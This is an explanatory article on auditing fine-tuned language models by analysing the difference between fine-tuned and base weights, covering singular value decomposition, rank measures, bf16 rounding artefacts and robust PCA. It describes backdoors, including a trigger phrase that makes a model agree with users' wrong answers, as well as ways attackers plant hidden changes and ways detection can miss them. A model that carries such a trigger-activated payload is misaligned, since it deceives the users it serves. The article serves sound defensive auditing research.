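# Reading fine-tuning weight differences as low-rank structure plus sparse outliers

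## What a weight difference is and why it might expose a hidden change

Fine-tuning is further training of a language model that has already been trained. Someone takes a published model, called the base, and trains it on a smaller set of examples so that, for example, it writes better code or answers in a particular style. This produces a new set of weights, called a checkpoint, which is often shared without the examples used to train it. In *Watch the Weights*, Zhong and Raghunathan (2025) counted more than 3,000 fine-tuned versions of one base, Llama-2 7B, on the model-sharing site Hugging Face in July 2025.

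An auditor deciding whether such a checkpoint is fit to use can often download the base model as well. The auditor doesn't have the training data, or any hint of what a hidden behaviour might be or which input would trigger it. But they can subtract the base weights from the fine-tuned ones to get the entire change that fine-tuning made to the weights.

Studies of this situation differ slightly in what the auditor has and may do. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, adds a few clean reference fine-tunes, which are ordinary fine-tunes of the same base that show what a normal difference looks like, and forbids the auditor to run the suspect model at all. In *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?* (Bulut, 2026), the auditor is a team that has commissioned a fine-tune from a supplier. The team has a short written brief of what the update should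 change and enough computing power to train reference fine-tunes itself. Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026), in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, point out that the whole approach assumes the base was benign and any hidden behaviour arrived through the fine-tuning. If the base already contained the behaviour and the fine-tuning left it alone, the subtraction cancels it out.

### Weight matrices and the residual stream

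Most language models are transformers, which process text as tokens (words or pieces of words). A transformer looks up a vector, or list of numbers, for each token, called its embedding, and passes it through a stack of layers. Most of what the model has learned is stored in weight matrices, tables of numbers that the layers multiply their input vectors by.

The layers pass information to one another through the residual stream, a running vector at each token position. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes this vector as the sum of the original embedding and the outputs of all earlier layers. Each layer takes its input from the stream through one linear projection and adds its output back through another, and the stream itself does no other processing.

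The matrices can be divided into readers, which take the residual stream as their input, and writers, which add their output to it. In the attention part of a layer, which moves information between positions, the readers are the query, key and value projections, and the writer is the output projection. In the MLP, which processes each position on its own, the readers are the matrices that compute the activity of the hidden units, or neurons, and the writer is the "down" projection. Column j of the down projection is the direction that neuron j adds to the stream when it is active, as Petrowitsch and colleagues explain, so a single column has a meaning by itself.

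For each matrix the weight difference is

ΔW = W(fine-tuned) − W(base).

If the same vector a enters both versions of the matrix, the two outputs differ by exactly ΔW·a. This makes ΔW worth studying on its own, since it is a matrix that maps inputs to outputs and contains only the change. But the equation holds for one matrix at a time. In the running model, changes in early layers alter the inputs to later layers, and the nonlinear steps in between mix the effects.

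### Finding the strong directions

A ΔW from a large model has millions of entries, and looking through them one by one would rarely help. The singular value decomposition (SVD) rewrites the matrix as a sum of simple pieces:

ΔW = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

In each piece, v is an input direction, u is an output direction, and the singular value σ is a strength. All the u's are at right angles to one another, and so are all the v's. For an input a, each piece computes how well a matches v, multiplies the result by σ, and outputs that much of u. The number of pieces with a strength above zero is the rank of the matrix.

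For example, let ΔW be the 2×2 matrix with rows (6.8, 5.2) and (7.4, 8.6). Multiplying its transpose by ΔW gives a matrix with rows (101, 99) and (99, 101). This matrix stretches the direction (1, 1) by a factor of 200 and the direction (1, −1) by a factor of 2, without turning either. Those are the two input directions, and the singular values are the square roots of the factors, about 14.1 and 1.4. Multiplying ΔW by each input direction gives the output directions. The input (1, 1) gives (12, 16), which points along (0.6, 0.8), and the input (1, −1) gives (1.6, −1.2), which points along (0.8, −0.6). The first piece has rows (6, 6) and (8, 8), the second has rows (0.8, −0.8) and (−0.6, 0.6), and they add up to ΔW.

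None of the four original entries stands out, yet the first piece holds 99% of the matrix's total squared size. Almost all this ΔW does is map one input pattern to one output pattern. An auditor hopes to find the same structure in a larger matrix. The signs of u and v carry no information on their own, because flipping both leaves the piece unchanged.

The meaning of the directions u and v depends on whether the matrix writes to the residual stream or reads from it. In a matrix that writes to the stream, u is the direction the change adds, and v is a pattern over the layer's hidden units. In a matrix that reads from the stream, v is the direction in the stream that the change responds to. An auditor therefore looks for the behaviour in the matrices that write and for its trigger in the matrices that read.

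### Fine-tunes that are low-rank by construction

A full fine-tune may change every entry of the matrices it trains. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, proposed a cheaper way that is now very common. Low-rank adaptation freezes the base matrix and trains two thin matrices beside it, B and A, whose product is the change:

ΔW = BA.

If the base matrix is d×k, then B is d×r and A is r×k, where the trainer chooses a small r. B starts at zero, so the model begins as an exact copy of the base. For a 4096×4096 matrix at r = 16, the two thin matrices hold 2 × 4096 × 16 = 131,072 numbers. The full matrix holds about 16.8 million, so the adapter is 0.78% of its size.

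The product BA has rank at most r. A supplier may ship A and B as a separate file, called a LoRA adapter, or add BA to the base weights and ship an ordinary-looking checkpoint. In the second case, subtracting the base weights recovers BA, apart from rounding error. Every LoRA fine-tune is low-rank, whether or not it is harmful, so low rank alone is not evidence of a problem, and the auditor has to find out what the few directions in the difference do.

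### What an auditor may be looking for

A backdoor is a hidden behaviour, called the payload, that appears only when the input has a particular feature, called the trigger. Khilar gives a harmless example in which a small model learns to answer questions about capital cities and ignore wrong suggestions. If a user asks for the capital of Peru and says they think it is Quito, the model answers Lima. But in a fraction of the training examples, the question begins with "Quartz ledger:" and the target answer agrees with the user. After training, the model answers Lima unless the trigger phrase appears, in which case it produces the payload, which is agreeing with the user's wrong suggestion. A trigger can also be looser than a phrase, such as any prompt on a certain topic.

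Black-box testing is a poor way to find the payload in such a model, because a test reveals it only if the input happens to contain the trigger. The tokenizer in Khilar's example splits "Quartz ledger:" into four tokens from a vocabulary of 49,152, and there are about 5.8 × 10¹⁸ possible four-token sequences. More efficient searches exist, and some backdoors slightly change ordinary answers, but a well-made one can leave ordinary behaviour almost unchanged.

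The weights are the same on every input, so whatever produces the payload is in the file even when the prompt doesn't contain the trigger, and an auditor can examine it without knowing the trigger. Bulut calls this a reason to try static analysis rather than proof that it beats testing. That seems right, because whatever produces the payload may still be hard to tell apart from everything else the fine-tuning changed.

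A weight difference may not reveal a hidden or suppressed capability that the base model already had. Unlearning is fine-tuning meant to remove some knowledge, such as how to carry out a dangerous procedure. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) cites earlier work in which the capability survived unlearning and a few more steps of training brought it back. The paper separates this from behaviours that a model can produce but rarely does. In the unlearning case, the base already had the knowledge, so ΔW should mostly contain the suppression. If an auditor finds a strong direction there, it may represent the suppression rather than the capability. If the base acquired a capability in its original training and the fine-tuning never touched it, ΔW contains no trace of it.

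The auditor may also want to know whether the fine-tune changed safety behaviour, especially the model's readiness to refuse harmful requests. Some people remove refusals on purpose, but fine-tuning can also weaken them by accident. *SafeTune* (2026), which presents a software library for auditing and repairing such damage, notes that fine-tuning on ordinary instructions, with no harmful examples, can make a model comply with harmful requests more often. Such a change usually needs no trigger, so ordinary tests have a fair chance of detecting it. Reading the weights might then help locate the change, but it would reveal little about intent, since an honest supplier can cause the same damage.

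### Why the change might stand out

Two hypotheses connect these hidden changes to the shape of ΔW. One is that a narrow lesson adds a few strong directions, which makes part of the difference low-rank. The way training works gives some reason to expect this. Petrowitsch and colleagues explain that each token position in the training data contributes a rank-one piece to the change, built from the vector the matrix received there and the error signal passed back to it. If hundreds of poisoned examples share a trigger and a payload, their inputs and error signals are similar, so their contributions add up along the same directions. Contributions from varied ordinary text point in many directions and partly cancel.

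The argument has two weaknesses. First, the sum of rank-one pieces is exact for plain gradient descent, but common optimisers rescale each entry separately, which blurs the pattern. Second, ordinary training examples also share a format, a tone and a kind of task. These regularities accumulate in the same way, so the strongest direction may well be a harmless one. *Rank Measures of Fine-Tuning Updates Need a Noise Baseline* (2026) describes the common intuition that a low-rank update suggests a small, targeted change and a full-rank update a diffuse one, but, as its title indicates, rank measures need to be compared with a noise baseline.

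The other hypothesis is that a targeted edit strongly alters a few places, which makes part of the difference sparse, meaning zero or nearly zero except for a few large entries, columns or rows. For example, an attacker can rewrite the output of a few neurons, which changes a few columns of a writer matrix, or train only the embeddings of the trigger's tokens, which changes a few rows of the embedding table. Ordinary fine-tuning also gives the hypothesis some support. *Spectral Unforgetting* (2026) cites a study in which transplanting about 0.01% of the parameters from a fine-tuned model into its base carried over more than 95% of the performance on the new task.

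Low rank and sparsity are different properties, and a search for one can miss the other. The 2×2 example had a dominant direction but no unusual entry. *Low-Rank Adaptation Redux for Large Models* (2026) mentions the opposite extreme, a scaled identity matrix, which is zero off its diagonal but has full rank. Its singular values are all equal, so an SVD would not single out any direction. A difference can also be both sparse and rank one, for example when it is confined to one neuron's column.

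Low-rank structure and sparse outliers also differ in how much they depend on coordinates. The residual stream has no built-in axes. Elhage and colleagues point out that rotating it, along with every matrix that interacts with it, would not change the model's behaviour. Such a rotation preserves the singular values of ΔW but spreads one large entry over many. A changed neuron column or token row remains a single column or row after the rotation. This is a reason to look for sparse changes first in meaningful units, neurons and tokens, and only then in single weights.

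A real difference would contain more than these two parts. *Spectral Unforgetting* models ΔW as a low-rank signal plus a remainder that behaves like random noise. Adding the sparse hypothesis gives a picture with three terms,

ΔW = L + S + noise,

where L is the low-rank part and S the sparse part. Robust PCA, a family of methods that split a matrix into a low-rank part and a sparse part, aims at just this kind of separation. The structure itself is familiar in machine learning: *Sparse corruption in low-rank matrix inference* (2025) points to its use in compressing and fine-tuning language models.

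Published audits, however, have tested the low-rank and sparse parts separately. Zhong and Raghunathan use the top singular directions of ΔW to monitor a model's inputs. *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* goes further and keeps only the dominant direction of each matrix. On the sparse side, Khilar describes earlier work that ranks vocabulary words by how far fine-tuning moved their embedding rows. Bulut comes closest to using both parts, with a one-page summary that draws on the 16 strongest directions of each writer matrix and the 32 neurons per layer whose columns changed most. But both lists come from the same undivided ΔW, so a neuron whose column is large only because it takes part in the strongest direction counts in both. A joint split would have to assign that change to L or to S.

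## Preparing the difference and measuring how concentrated it is

Subtracting one model's weights from another's gives a result even when the models are unrelated. The file format can also remove much of what training changed, or add changes that training never made. None of these problems produces an error message, so an auditor has to check for them before interpreting the difference, ΔW.

### Is it the right base?

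As a quick check that the two models are a true pair, the auditor flattens both versions of each matrix into vectors and computes the cosine between them. Identical matrices score 1, and independently initialised ones score about 0 because their entries are uncorrelated. Most fine-tuning changes the weights only a little, so a true pair should score close to 1. For example, if ΔW is a tenth the size of W and points in an unrelated direction, the cosine is 1/√(1 + 0.1²), or about 0.995.

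In *Rank Measures of Fine-Tuning Updates Need a Noise Baseline*, Altaf ran this check on released models. Seven pairs of a base model and its instruction-tuned version all scored 0.99 or more. But the supervised fine-tuning (SFT) checkpoint of OLMo 2 1B, a small open model whose developers published each training stage, scored 0.00 against the main release of the base model. The SFT checkpoint was trained on example answers, and it does not share a random initialisation with that release. Altaf found the checkpoint that had actually been fine-tuned in a side branch of the base model's repository, and that pair scored 0.995.

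The difference between the two unrelated models still looked like an ordinary fine-tuning update. Its stable rank, a measure of concentration explained below, was 0.077 of the maximum, close to the real update's 0.080 and far from random noise's 0.336. An auditor who skipped the cosine would have gone on to interpret the strong directions of a matrix that does not reflect any fine-tuning.

The size of the difference is a less reliable warning. Two unrelated matrices of equal size differ by √2 times that size, or 141%, but Altaf measured a genuine update of 156% in Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a mathematics specialist trained on far more data than a typical fine-tune. The three specialist models in the study had cosines between 0.20 and 0.60, so heavy training can also produce a low cosine.

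A model closely related to the true base is harder to rule out. OLMo's developers ran the last part of the base model's training three times. The final checkpoints of the two exploratory runs scored 0.991 against the SFT model, only slightly less than the true base. Subtracting one of them would mix the fine-tuning with the differences between the runs, so an auditor with several candidate bases should compare them all.

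*Independence Tests for Language Models* (2025) offers a more formal option, a statistical test of whether two models started from independent random initialisations. It identified every related pair among the 210 possible pairs of 21 open models. The paper also offers a test based on hidden activations, which is meant to work even if someone has deliberately transformed the weights, for example by reordering hidden units, in a way that would make a plain subtraction useless.

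### What rounding erases and what it adds

Released checkpoints usually store each weight in bf16, a 16-bit format that keeps eight significant binary digits. Near 0.02, neighbouring bf16 numbers are about 0.00012 apart. If a training step adds 0.00001 to a weight that has one of these values, the result rounds back to the old value and the change is lost.

Whether small updates add up over many steps depends on how the trainer stored the weights. In standard mixed-precision training, the optimiser updates a copy in fp32, a 32-bit format. A hundred steps of 0.00001 in the same direction then add up to 0.001, about eight bf16 spacings, and the change appears in the released file. Without the fp32 copy, the weight rounds back to its old value after every step, so it is unchanged after a hundred steps. Miahi and Belilovsky (2026), in *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient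 Distributed RL*, call such an update "absorbed" and point out that pure bf16 training loses it permanently.

Altaf's first round of experiments stored the weights in bf16, and between 77% and 98% of them never changed. The measured "update" was an artefact of rounding. With fp32 weights, at most about one weight in 100,000 stayed the same.

Other training codebases make the same mistake. *Full-Weight VLA Fine-Tuning Without an fp32 Master Copy Silently Erases Most Updates* (Singh, 2026) examined 12 open codebases for fine-tuning vision-language-action models, which control robots. In nine of them, a default or documented recipe kept trainable weights in bf16 with no fp32 copy. Five of the nine train LoRA adapters at learning rates high enough for typical updates to survive, but the other four train full weight matrices. In Singh's own runs without the copy, checks every 100 steps showed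 that rounding had erased at least 79% of the updates, even though the training loss kept falling.

The loss is also visible in published files. In 40 released fine-tunes of SmolVLA, a small robot model, Singh found that a median of 22% of the entries in six weight matrices were bit-identical to the base, compared with 0.1% for a model trained from scratch. Language models may be fine-tuned differently, but an auditor can count the unchanged entries in any checkpoint the same way.

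The count of exact zeros matters because a difference full of them looks like a targeted edit, even when rounding produced them. The spacing between bf16 numbers grows with the size of the weight, so the same small update can change a small weight and leave a large one unchanged. Zeros produced this way mostly mark the base model's large weights and reveal little about what the trainer wanted to change. *AuroraRL* (2026) reports an extreme case from reinforcement learning, in which only 1.27% of the weights that moved in fp32 during one step still differed after rounding to bf16. An auditor compares the start and end of training, so will usually see more changed weights, but the share still depends on the training method. In *The Path Not Taken*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found 36–92% of weights unchanged after reinforcement learning and typically 0.6–18.8% after SFT.

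Rounding can also exaggerate a change. If a developer keeps two versions of a model in fp32 and rounds each one to bf16 for release, a true change of 0.00001 in weights near 0.02 moves about one weight in twelve to the next bf16 value. For those weights, the published difference is 0.00012, twelve times too large. Over a whole matrix, these errors act like weak noise and add many small singular values to ΔW that did not come from training. As a result, a merged LoRA adapter of rank 16 can look full-rank after subtraction.

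Altaf separates the two by estimating a "rounding floor". The method simulates random rounding errors for both checkpoints, subtracts one set from the other, and takes the largest singular value of the result. Rounding alone cannot create a direction with a larger singular value than this, because Weyl's inequality limits how far adding one matrix can shift the singular values of another.

A rough estimate of the floor follows from the fact that the largest singular value of an m×n noise matrix is about √m + √n times the standard deviation of its entries. In a 1000×1000 matrix with all weights near 0.02, the combined rounding errors have a standard deviation of about 0.00005, so the floor is about 0.00005 × 63, or 0.003. The simulation tends to overstate the problem, because when a weight barely changes, its two rounding errors are nearly the same and cancel. Altaf therefore also reports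 the share of exact zeros.

In nine of the twelve released pairs that Altaf tested this way, 91–100% of the directions were above the floor. For Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, 78% were. The share was much lower for the last two training stages of OLMo 2 1B. It was 13% after preference training, with 39% of the entries exactly zero, and 3% after reinforcement learning, with 52% of the entries exactly zero. Both stages had changed the weights by less than half a percent, so a small update from an honest developer can be mostly unreadable in bf16.

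### Five measures of the same matrix

The literal rank of a clean difference is almost no help in judging how many directions it really uses, because it counts even the faint directions that come from rounding. A full-rank difference may still have most of its strength in a few directions. *Sparsity May Be All You Need* (Rios, Dognin and colleagues, 2025) computed the literal rank for the instruction-tuned versions of Gemma 2B and Mistral 7B. Every MLP, key and value matrix had a full-rank difference, and most query and output matrices fell short of full rank by fewer than 75 directions. The clearest exception was Gemma's token embedding, with a rank of 97 out of a possible 2,048.

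Researchers therefore use softer measures, and Altaf compares five. Several of them use the quantity

pᵢ = σᵢ² / (σ₁² + σ₂² + …),

which is the share of the matrix's total squared size, or energy, in direction i. If a matrix had k equally strong directions and nothing else, the 90% energy rank would be about 0.9k and the other four measures would all equal k. They disagree when the strengths are unequal, as a worked example shows.

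A 1000×1000 matrix of independent random numbers with variance 1 has an energy of about 1,000,000, one unit per entry. Its largest singular value is about √1000 + √1000 = 63.2, whose square is about 4,000. The stable rank is the energy divided by this square, or about 250.

Adding a single direction of strength 200 raises the energy to about 1,040,000. The largest singular value becomes about 205 rather than 200 because the noise adds a little to the new direction. The stable rank falls to 1,040,000 / 205², or about 25, although the other 999 directions are still noise. Random matrix theory gives approximate values for the other measures.

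| Measure | Definition | Noise | Noise plus one direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold count | how many σᵢ are at least 1% of σ₁ | 987 | 959 |
| Entropy effective rank | exp(−Σ qᵢ log qᵢ), where qᵢ = σᵢ / Σσⱼ | 805 | 799 |
| 90% energy rank | how many of the strongest directions it takes to reach 90% of the energy | 510 | 504 |
| Participation ratio | 1 / Σpᵢ² | 500 | 287 |
| Stable rank | Σσᵢ² / σ₁², which equals 1/p₁ | 250 | 25 |

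An auditor who used the entropy effective rank or the 90% energy rank would see a change of about 1% and could easily miss the new direction, while the stable rank would show a tenfold drop. All the numbers are correct, but they measure different things. The threshold count counts a direction with 2% of the top strength the same as the top direction, while the stable rank depends only on the top direction's share of the energy.

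Altaf shows that three of the measures are related through the formula

R_α = (Σ pᵢ^α)^(1/(1−α)).

At α = 0, R_α counts all the nonzero directions, which the threshold count approximates. At α = 2 it is the participation ratio, and as α goes to infinity it approaches the stable rank. A larger α gives more weight to the strong directions. R_α never rises as α grows for any matrix, including noise, so a stable rank far below the threshold count does not by itself show that an update is concentrated. Showing that requires comparing the update with noise on the same measure.

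For the stable rank, the noise value follows from the two facts used above. An m×n matrix of unit-variance noise has energy of about mn and a largest singular value of about √m + √n, which gives

stable rank of noise ≈ mn / (√m + √n)².

This is a quarter of the maximum rank for a square matrix, but a larger fraction for a long, narrow one. For the 128×896 key matrices of Qwen2.5-0.5B, the formula gives 0.53 of the maximum, and Altaf measured 0.536 on the difference between two random initialisations. Because shape affects the result, raw stable ranks from different kinds of matrix are not comparable, so Altaf reports how far an update's stable rank falls below that of noise of the same shape.

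Measures based on singular values cannot reveal a direction that is too weak. In the 1000×1000 example, an added direction starts to stand out only when its strength exceeds √1000, or about 32. Below that, the largest singular value stays near 63 and the stable rank stays near 250. A real ΔW is not plain noise, so its threshold will be different, but a faint change could still leave all five numbers unchanged.

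### What ordinary fine-tuning looks like

Altaf used these measures in a controlled experiment on two small base models, Qwen2.5-0.5B and SmolLM2-360M. Each was fully fine-tuned on four kinds of text: instructions with answers, Wikipedia articles, Python code, and Wikipedia articles with the words shuffled within each article. All four used the same optimiser settings and the same number of training tokens, a little under two million per pass for three passes. The table gives averages over all attention and MLP matrices, with the stable rank as a fraction of the maximum rank. The noise row comes from pairs of random initialisations.

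| | Qwen: stable rank | Qwen: energy in top direction | SmolLM2: stable rank | SmolLM2: energy in top direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions | 0.097 | 4.2% | 0.025 | 8.3% |
| Wikipedia | 0.093 | 4.0% | 0.020 | 9.6% |
| Code | 0.094 | 3.8% | 0.034 | 5.5% |
| Shuffled words | 0.042 | 9.0% | 0.009 | 21.0% |
| Noise | 0.436 | 0.6% | 0.354 | 0.5% |
| Base weights | 0.178 | 2.2% | 0.140 | 1.6% |

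Every update was far more concentrated than noise by this measure. The Qwen instruction update used 97% of the possible directions by the threshold count, and noise used 99.6%. Altaf had started with that count and concluded that fine-tuning looks almost like noise. The same update scored 12% below noise on entropy effective rank, 25% below on 90% energy rank, 50% below on participation ratio and 78% below on stable rank.

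These gaps suggest that the updates have more than one strong direction. In the worked example, adding a single direction changed the entropy and energy ranks by only about 1%. After its top direction is removed, the Qwen instruction update has a stable rank of 0.126, far below the 0.440 for noise treated the same way. Altaf describes the typical update as a few strong directions and a long, slowly fading tail. The tail still holds most of the energy, so neither "low-rank" nor "full-rank" is a good description.

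The kind of text made little difference on Qwen. The stable ranks for instructions, Wikipedia and code were within 0.005 of one another, too close to separate from the variation between layers. On SmolLM2 the text did affect how concentrated the updates were, with code the least concentrated, Wikipedia the most, and instructions in between. The code runs had taken fewer optimiser steps because the files are long. When Altaf trained on code for as many steps as on instructions, the code updates became even less concentrated, with stable ranks of 0.114 on Qwen and 0.042 on SmolLM2.

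Fine-tuning on shuffled words, where there is little to learn beyond how often each word occurs, produced the most concentrated updates. Altaf doesn't know why. One possible explanation is that the update mainly pushes the model's output towards frequent tokens, but the strongest directions of the instruction and code updates also aligned with token frequency in the later layers. The result makes it harder to interpret a low stable rank as a sign that the model learned something narrow and purposeful.

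Altaf also tested preference training, which many developers use to shape a model's tone and refusals. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a model on pairs of answers to favour the chosen one over the rejected one. Altaf applied it to the Qwen instruction model with 10,000 pairs. A control run used the same pairs but swapped the chosen and rejected answers in a random half, which left no consistent preference to learn.

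On about 190 held-out pairs, the real run matched the preference labels 65% of the time (74% with a second random seed), while the control was at chance, 51%. But the two updates had the same size and nearly the same stable rank, 0.053 for the real run and 0.055 for the control. At least for this one model and a modest amount of preference learning, almost none of the concentration came from learning the preferences.

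The directions themselves are more informative. Altaf measured the overlap between the 16 strongest output directions of pairs of updates, where 1 means that they span the same space. On SmolLM2, runs on the same kind of text with different seeds overlapped by 0.34–0.51. Runs on instructions, Wikipedia and code overlapped with one another by only 0.12–0.13, compared with 0.02 for random directions. So the directions depend on the training text, but some seem to be common to fine-tuning in general.

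This overlap ignores sign, so it could not separate real preferences from swapped ones, which push the model in the opposite direction. A signed cosine between whole updates did better, at 0.084 between the two real runs, 0.040 between the first real run and the control, and 0.001 between the second real run and the control. The runs shared some of their training pairs, and the first real run and the control shared all of theirs, so these numbers do not measure preference learning alone.

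Thirteen pairs of released models, with up to 8 billion parameters, followed the same general pattern. Their threshold counts were 91–99% of the maximum, and their stable ranks were 1.6 to 27 times below noise. Alignment training didn't stand out here either. Among the 0.5B versions of Qwen2.5, the instruction-tuned model had a less concentrated update (0.280) than the code specialist (0.194). At 1.5B, the instruction-tuned model had a more concentrated update (0.051) than the code and mathematics specialists (about 0.2).

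None of Altaf's runs contained a backdoor, so the experiments don't show whether one would add something measurable. They do show that an auditor needs more than a noise baseline, because harmless updates also fall far below noise. In the OLMo case, so did the difference between two unrelated models. A fairer comparison is with clean reference fine-tunes that match the suspect model in base, type of data, amount of training and optimiser. The optimiser matters because, according to *Spectrally Targeted Muon* (2026), the common optimiser AdamW builds up a matrix from many low-rank steps, while the newer Muon makes a full-rank change in a single step, so the same learned behaviour might have a different spectrum under each.

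Measuring ΔW, rather than the full weights before and after, also matters. Wu and colleagues argued in 2025 that post-training is superficial because it barely changes the entropy effective rank of W. Altaf reproduced the measurement on Qwen3-0.6B, where post-training changed that rank by 0.13%. A random update of the same size changed it by only 0.5% but reduced the base model's accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, from 59.5% to between 4% and 6%. Because the effective rank of W barely changes even when the model breaks, it is unlikely to reveal a backdoor.

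The entropy effective rank is also a poor guide to how many directions to keep. Using it as the cutoff for the same model's update would keep 83% of the directions and 98.9% of the energy. Wu and colleagues proposed shrinking the remaining directions to improve the model, but in Altaf's tests this had no detectable effect on GSM8K. Scaling the whole update down to about three quarters of its size, without selecting any directions, raised accuracy from 62.3% to 65.8%.

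### Earlier claims about low rank

The belief that fine-tuning is low-rank goes back to a result about intrinsic dimension, which is slightly different from rank. In *Intrinsic Dimensionality Explains the Effectiveness of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, Aghajanyan, Zettlemoyer and Gupta (2020) froze a model and trained only d numbers, which a fixed random projection mapped to changes in all the model's parameters. They looked for the smallest d that reached 90% of the performance of full fine-tuning. For RoBERTa-Large, which has hundreds of millions of parameters, about 200 numbers were enough for a paraphrase-detection task with about 3,700 training examples, and about 800 were enough for one with a much larger training set.

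This shows that a good solution exists in a small random subspace, which helped motivate LoRA. It doesn't show that ordinary fine-tuning finds such a solution. Even in such a solution, the ΔW for a single matrix can have full rank, because the random projection can spread each of the 200 numbers over every entry of the matrix.

In *Efficient Storage of Fine-Tuned Models via Low-Rank Approximation of Weight Residuals*, Ryu, Seo and Yoo (2023) plotted the singular values of full fine-tuning updates to RoBERTa-Large against a noise curve and found the updates more concentrated than both noise and the base weights. When they kept only the 8 strongest directions per matrix, the model's average score on a standard set of language tasks was 86.2, compared with 89.4 for the full update. With 256 directions, it was 89.1.

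So a few directions can account for most of the ordinary behaviour, but not all of it. On one of the larger tasks, accuracy fell from 90.1% to 83.7% with 8 directions. A benchmark average is also a poor test for a backdoor, so these results do not guarantee that the strongest directions would include one.

In *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less*, Biderman, Portes and colleagues (2024) make the opposite claim, that full fine-tuning is "high rank". They continued training Llama-2 7B on up to 20 billion tokens of code and computed the 90% energy rank of the weight changes. Even at the earliest checkpoint, after 250 million tokens, this rank was 10 to 100 times that of a typical LoRA adapter, and it grew with further training. For one 4096×4096 query matrix, it took about half of all directions to reach 90% of the energy. Adding weak random noise to a weight matrix gave similar spectra.

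A square matrix of pure noise needs about 51% of its directions to reach 90% of the energy, as in the worked example, and adding one strong direction barely changes this. A 90% energy rank of about half therefore doesn't rule out a few directions that are much stronger than the rest. Biderman and colleagues noted that low-rank solutions might exist even if training doesn't typically find them, and that shorter fine-tuning on instructions might give lower ranks than their long runs on code.

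*LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues, 2024) compares the fine-tuned matrix with the base matrix instead of analysing ΔW alone. It looks for "intruder dimensions", meaning strong singular directions of the fine-tuned matrix that have low cosine similarity with every singular direction of the base. LoRA fine-tunes of RoBERTa and Llama models had many of them among the ten strongest directions of each matrix. Full fine-tunes had almost none, and a LoRA run with a very high rank of 2,048 had none. In a RoBERTa test, the updates from full fine-tuning consistently had an effective rank above 400.

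Xie and Alanwar (2026) calculated in *The Intruder Threshold* how strong an update must be before an intruder appears, using the same theory of noise plus a few added directions that gives the limit in the 1000×1000 example. Their full fine-tunes of Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B had participation ratios of about 385 and 345, compared with about 2,048 for noise in a 4096×4096 matrix. The updates were therefore more concentrated than noise, but still spread widely enough that their strongest new direction typically had less than 1% of the strength needed to become an intruder.

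LoRA concentrates a comparable amount of change in far fewer directions and often crosses the threshold, though how often depends heavily on the base model. Among Xie and Alanwar's rank-256 adapters, all from ordinary training, the share of matrices with an intruder ranged from none in OLMo-2 to 91% in Mistral. An intruder in a suspect checkpoint is therefore more likely to come from LoRA training than from a backdoor. A full fine-tune without intruders may still contain a hidden change, because one of the strongest directions in ΔW can be far too weak to stand out in the full weights.

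## Splitting the difference into a low-rank part and a sparse part

An auditor can compute the strongest directions of ΔW and list its largest entries separately, but each kind of change can distort the search for the other. Suppose a fine-tune changed every entry of a 1000×1000 matrix by 0.2 and also added 200 to one weight. Each change alone is a rank-one matrix with a singular value of 200. An SVD of their sum returns two pieces, with singular values of about 206 and 194, and each piece is an equal mixture of the two changes, so neither output direction would be easy to interpret.

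Robust PCA estimates the low-rank and sparse parts together. Candès, Li and colleagues presented the standard method in *Robust Principal Component Analysis?* (2009) to recover a low-rank matrix from data with a few badly corrupted entries. They note that a single such entry can move ordinary PCA's estimate arbitrarily far from the truth. Their examples came from video, where the static background is low-rank and the people walking past are sparse. For an auditor, either part could contain the hidden change.

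### The optimisation problem

Ideally, a program would find the L with the lowest rank and the S with the fewest nonzero entries that add up to ΔW. Chandrasekaran, Sanghavi and colleagues (2009), in *Rank-Sparsity Incoherence for Matrix Decomposition*, point out that this is NP-hard in general, so no known algorithm solves every case in a reasonable time. Both groups replace the two counts with sums:

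minimise ‖L‖* + λ‖S‖₁ subject to L + S = ΔW.

The nuclear norm ‖L‖* is the sum of the singular values of L. The ℓ₁ norm ‖S‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the entries of S. The number λ sets the penalty on the entries of S relative to the singular values of L. This version is convex, so a solver cannot get stuck at a local minimum that isn't global. For an m×n matrix, Candès and colleagues use λ = 1/√max(m,n).

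For a 1000×1000 matrix, λ is about 0.0316. The table compares the penalty for assigning each of three simple changes entirely to L with the penalty for assigning it entirely to S. Each affected entry changes by 1.

| Change | Cost in L | Cost in S |
|---|---|---|
| One entry | 1 | 0.03 |
| All 1000 entries of one column | 31.6 | 31.6 |
| All 1,000,000 entries (rank one) | 1,000 | 31,623 |

The single entry is much cheaper in S and the dense change is much cheaper in L, as intended. The column is a tie.

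For a matrix of this size, everything goes to S if λ is below 0.001 and to L if λ is above 1. The recommended value is the geometric mean of those two limits.

### When the split has a unique answer

A matrix with one nonzero entry is both sparse and rank one, so no method can determine which part it came from. Candès and colleagues rule out such cases with two conditions.

The incoherence condition requires the singular vectors of the low-rank part L to be spread out. If L has rank r and m rows, and the columns of U are its output directions, then each row of U must have squared length at most μr/m, where μ measures how concentrated the directions are. The same limit applies to the input directions V, with the number of columns of L in place of m, and a related limit applies to the entries of UVᵀ. For a single direction, μ is 1 if the direction is spread evenly over all its coordinates and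 equals the number of coordinates if it lies along just one.

The other condition is that the nonzero entries of S are at random positions. Their sizes and signs can be anything.

Under these conditions, Candès and colleagues prove that the program recovers L and S exactly, with a probability that quickly approaches 1 as the matrix grows. The rank of L may be as high as a constant times n/(μ(log n)²), and S may fill a constant fraction of the matrix. The theorem doesn't give the constants, but simulations suggest they are fairly large. In one test with 1000×1000 matrices, L had rank 50 and the sparse part changed 50,000 entries by 1 or −1, about 140 times the size of a typical entry of L. The program found the right rank and number of changed entries, and its relative error in L was about one in a million.

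This accuracy depends on ΔW being the sum of a low-rank matrix and a sparse one. The program returns an L and an S for any input, even one without this structure.

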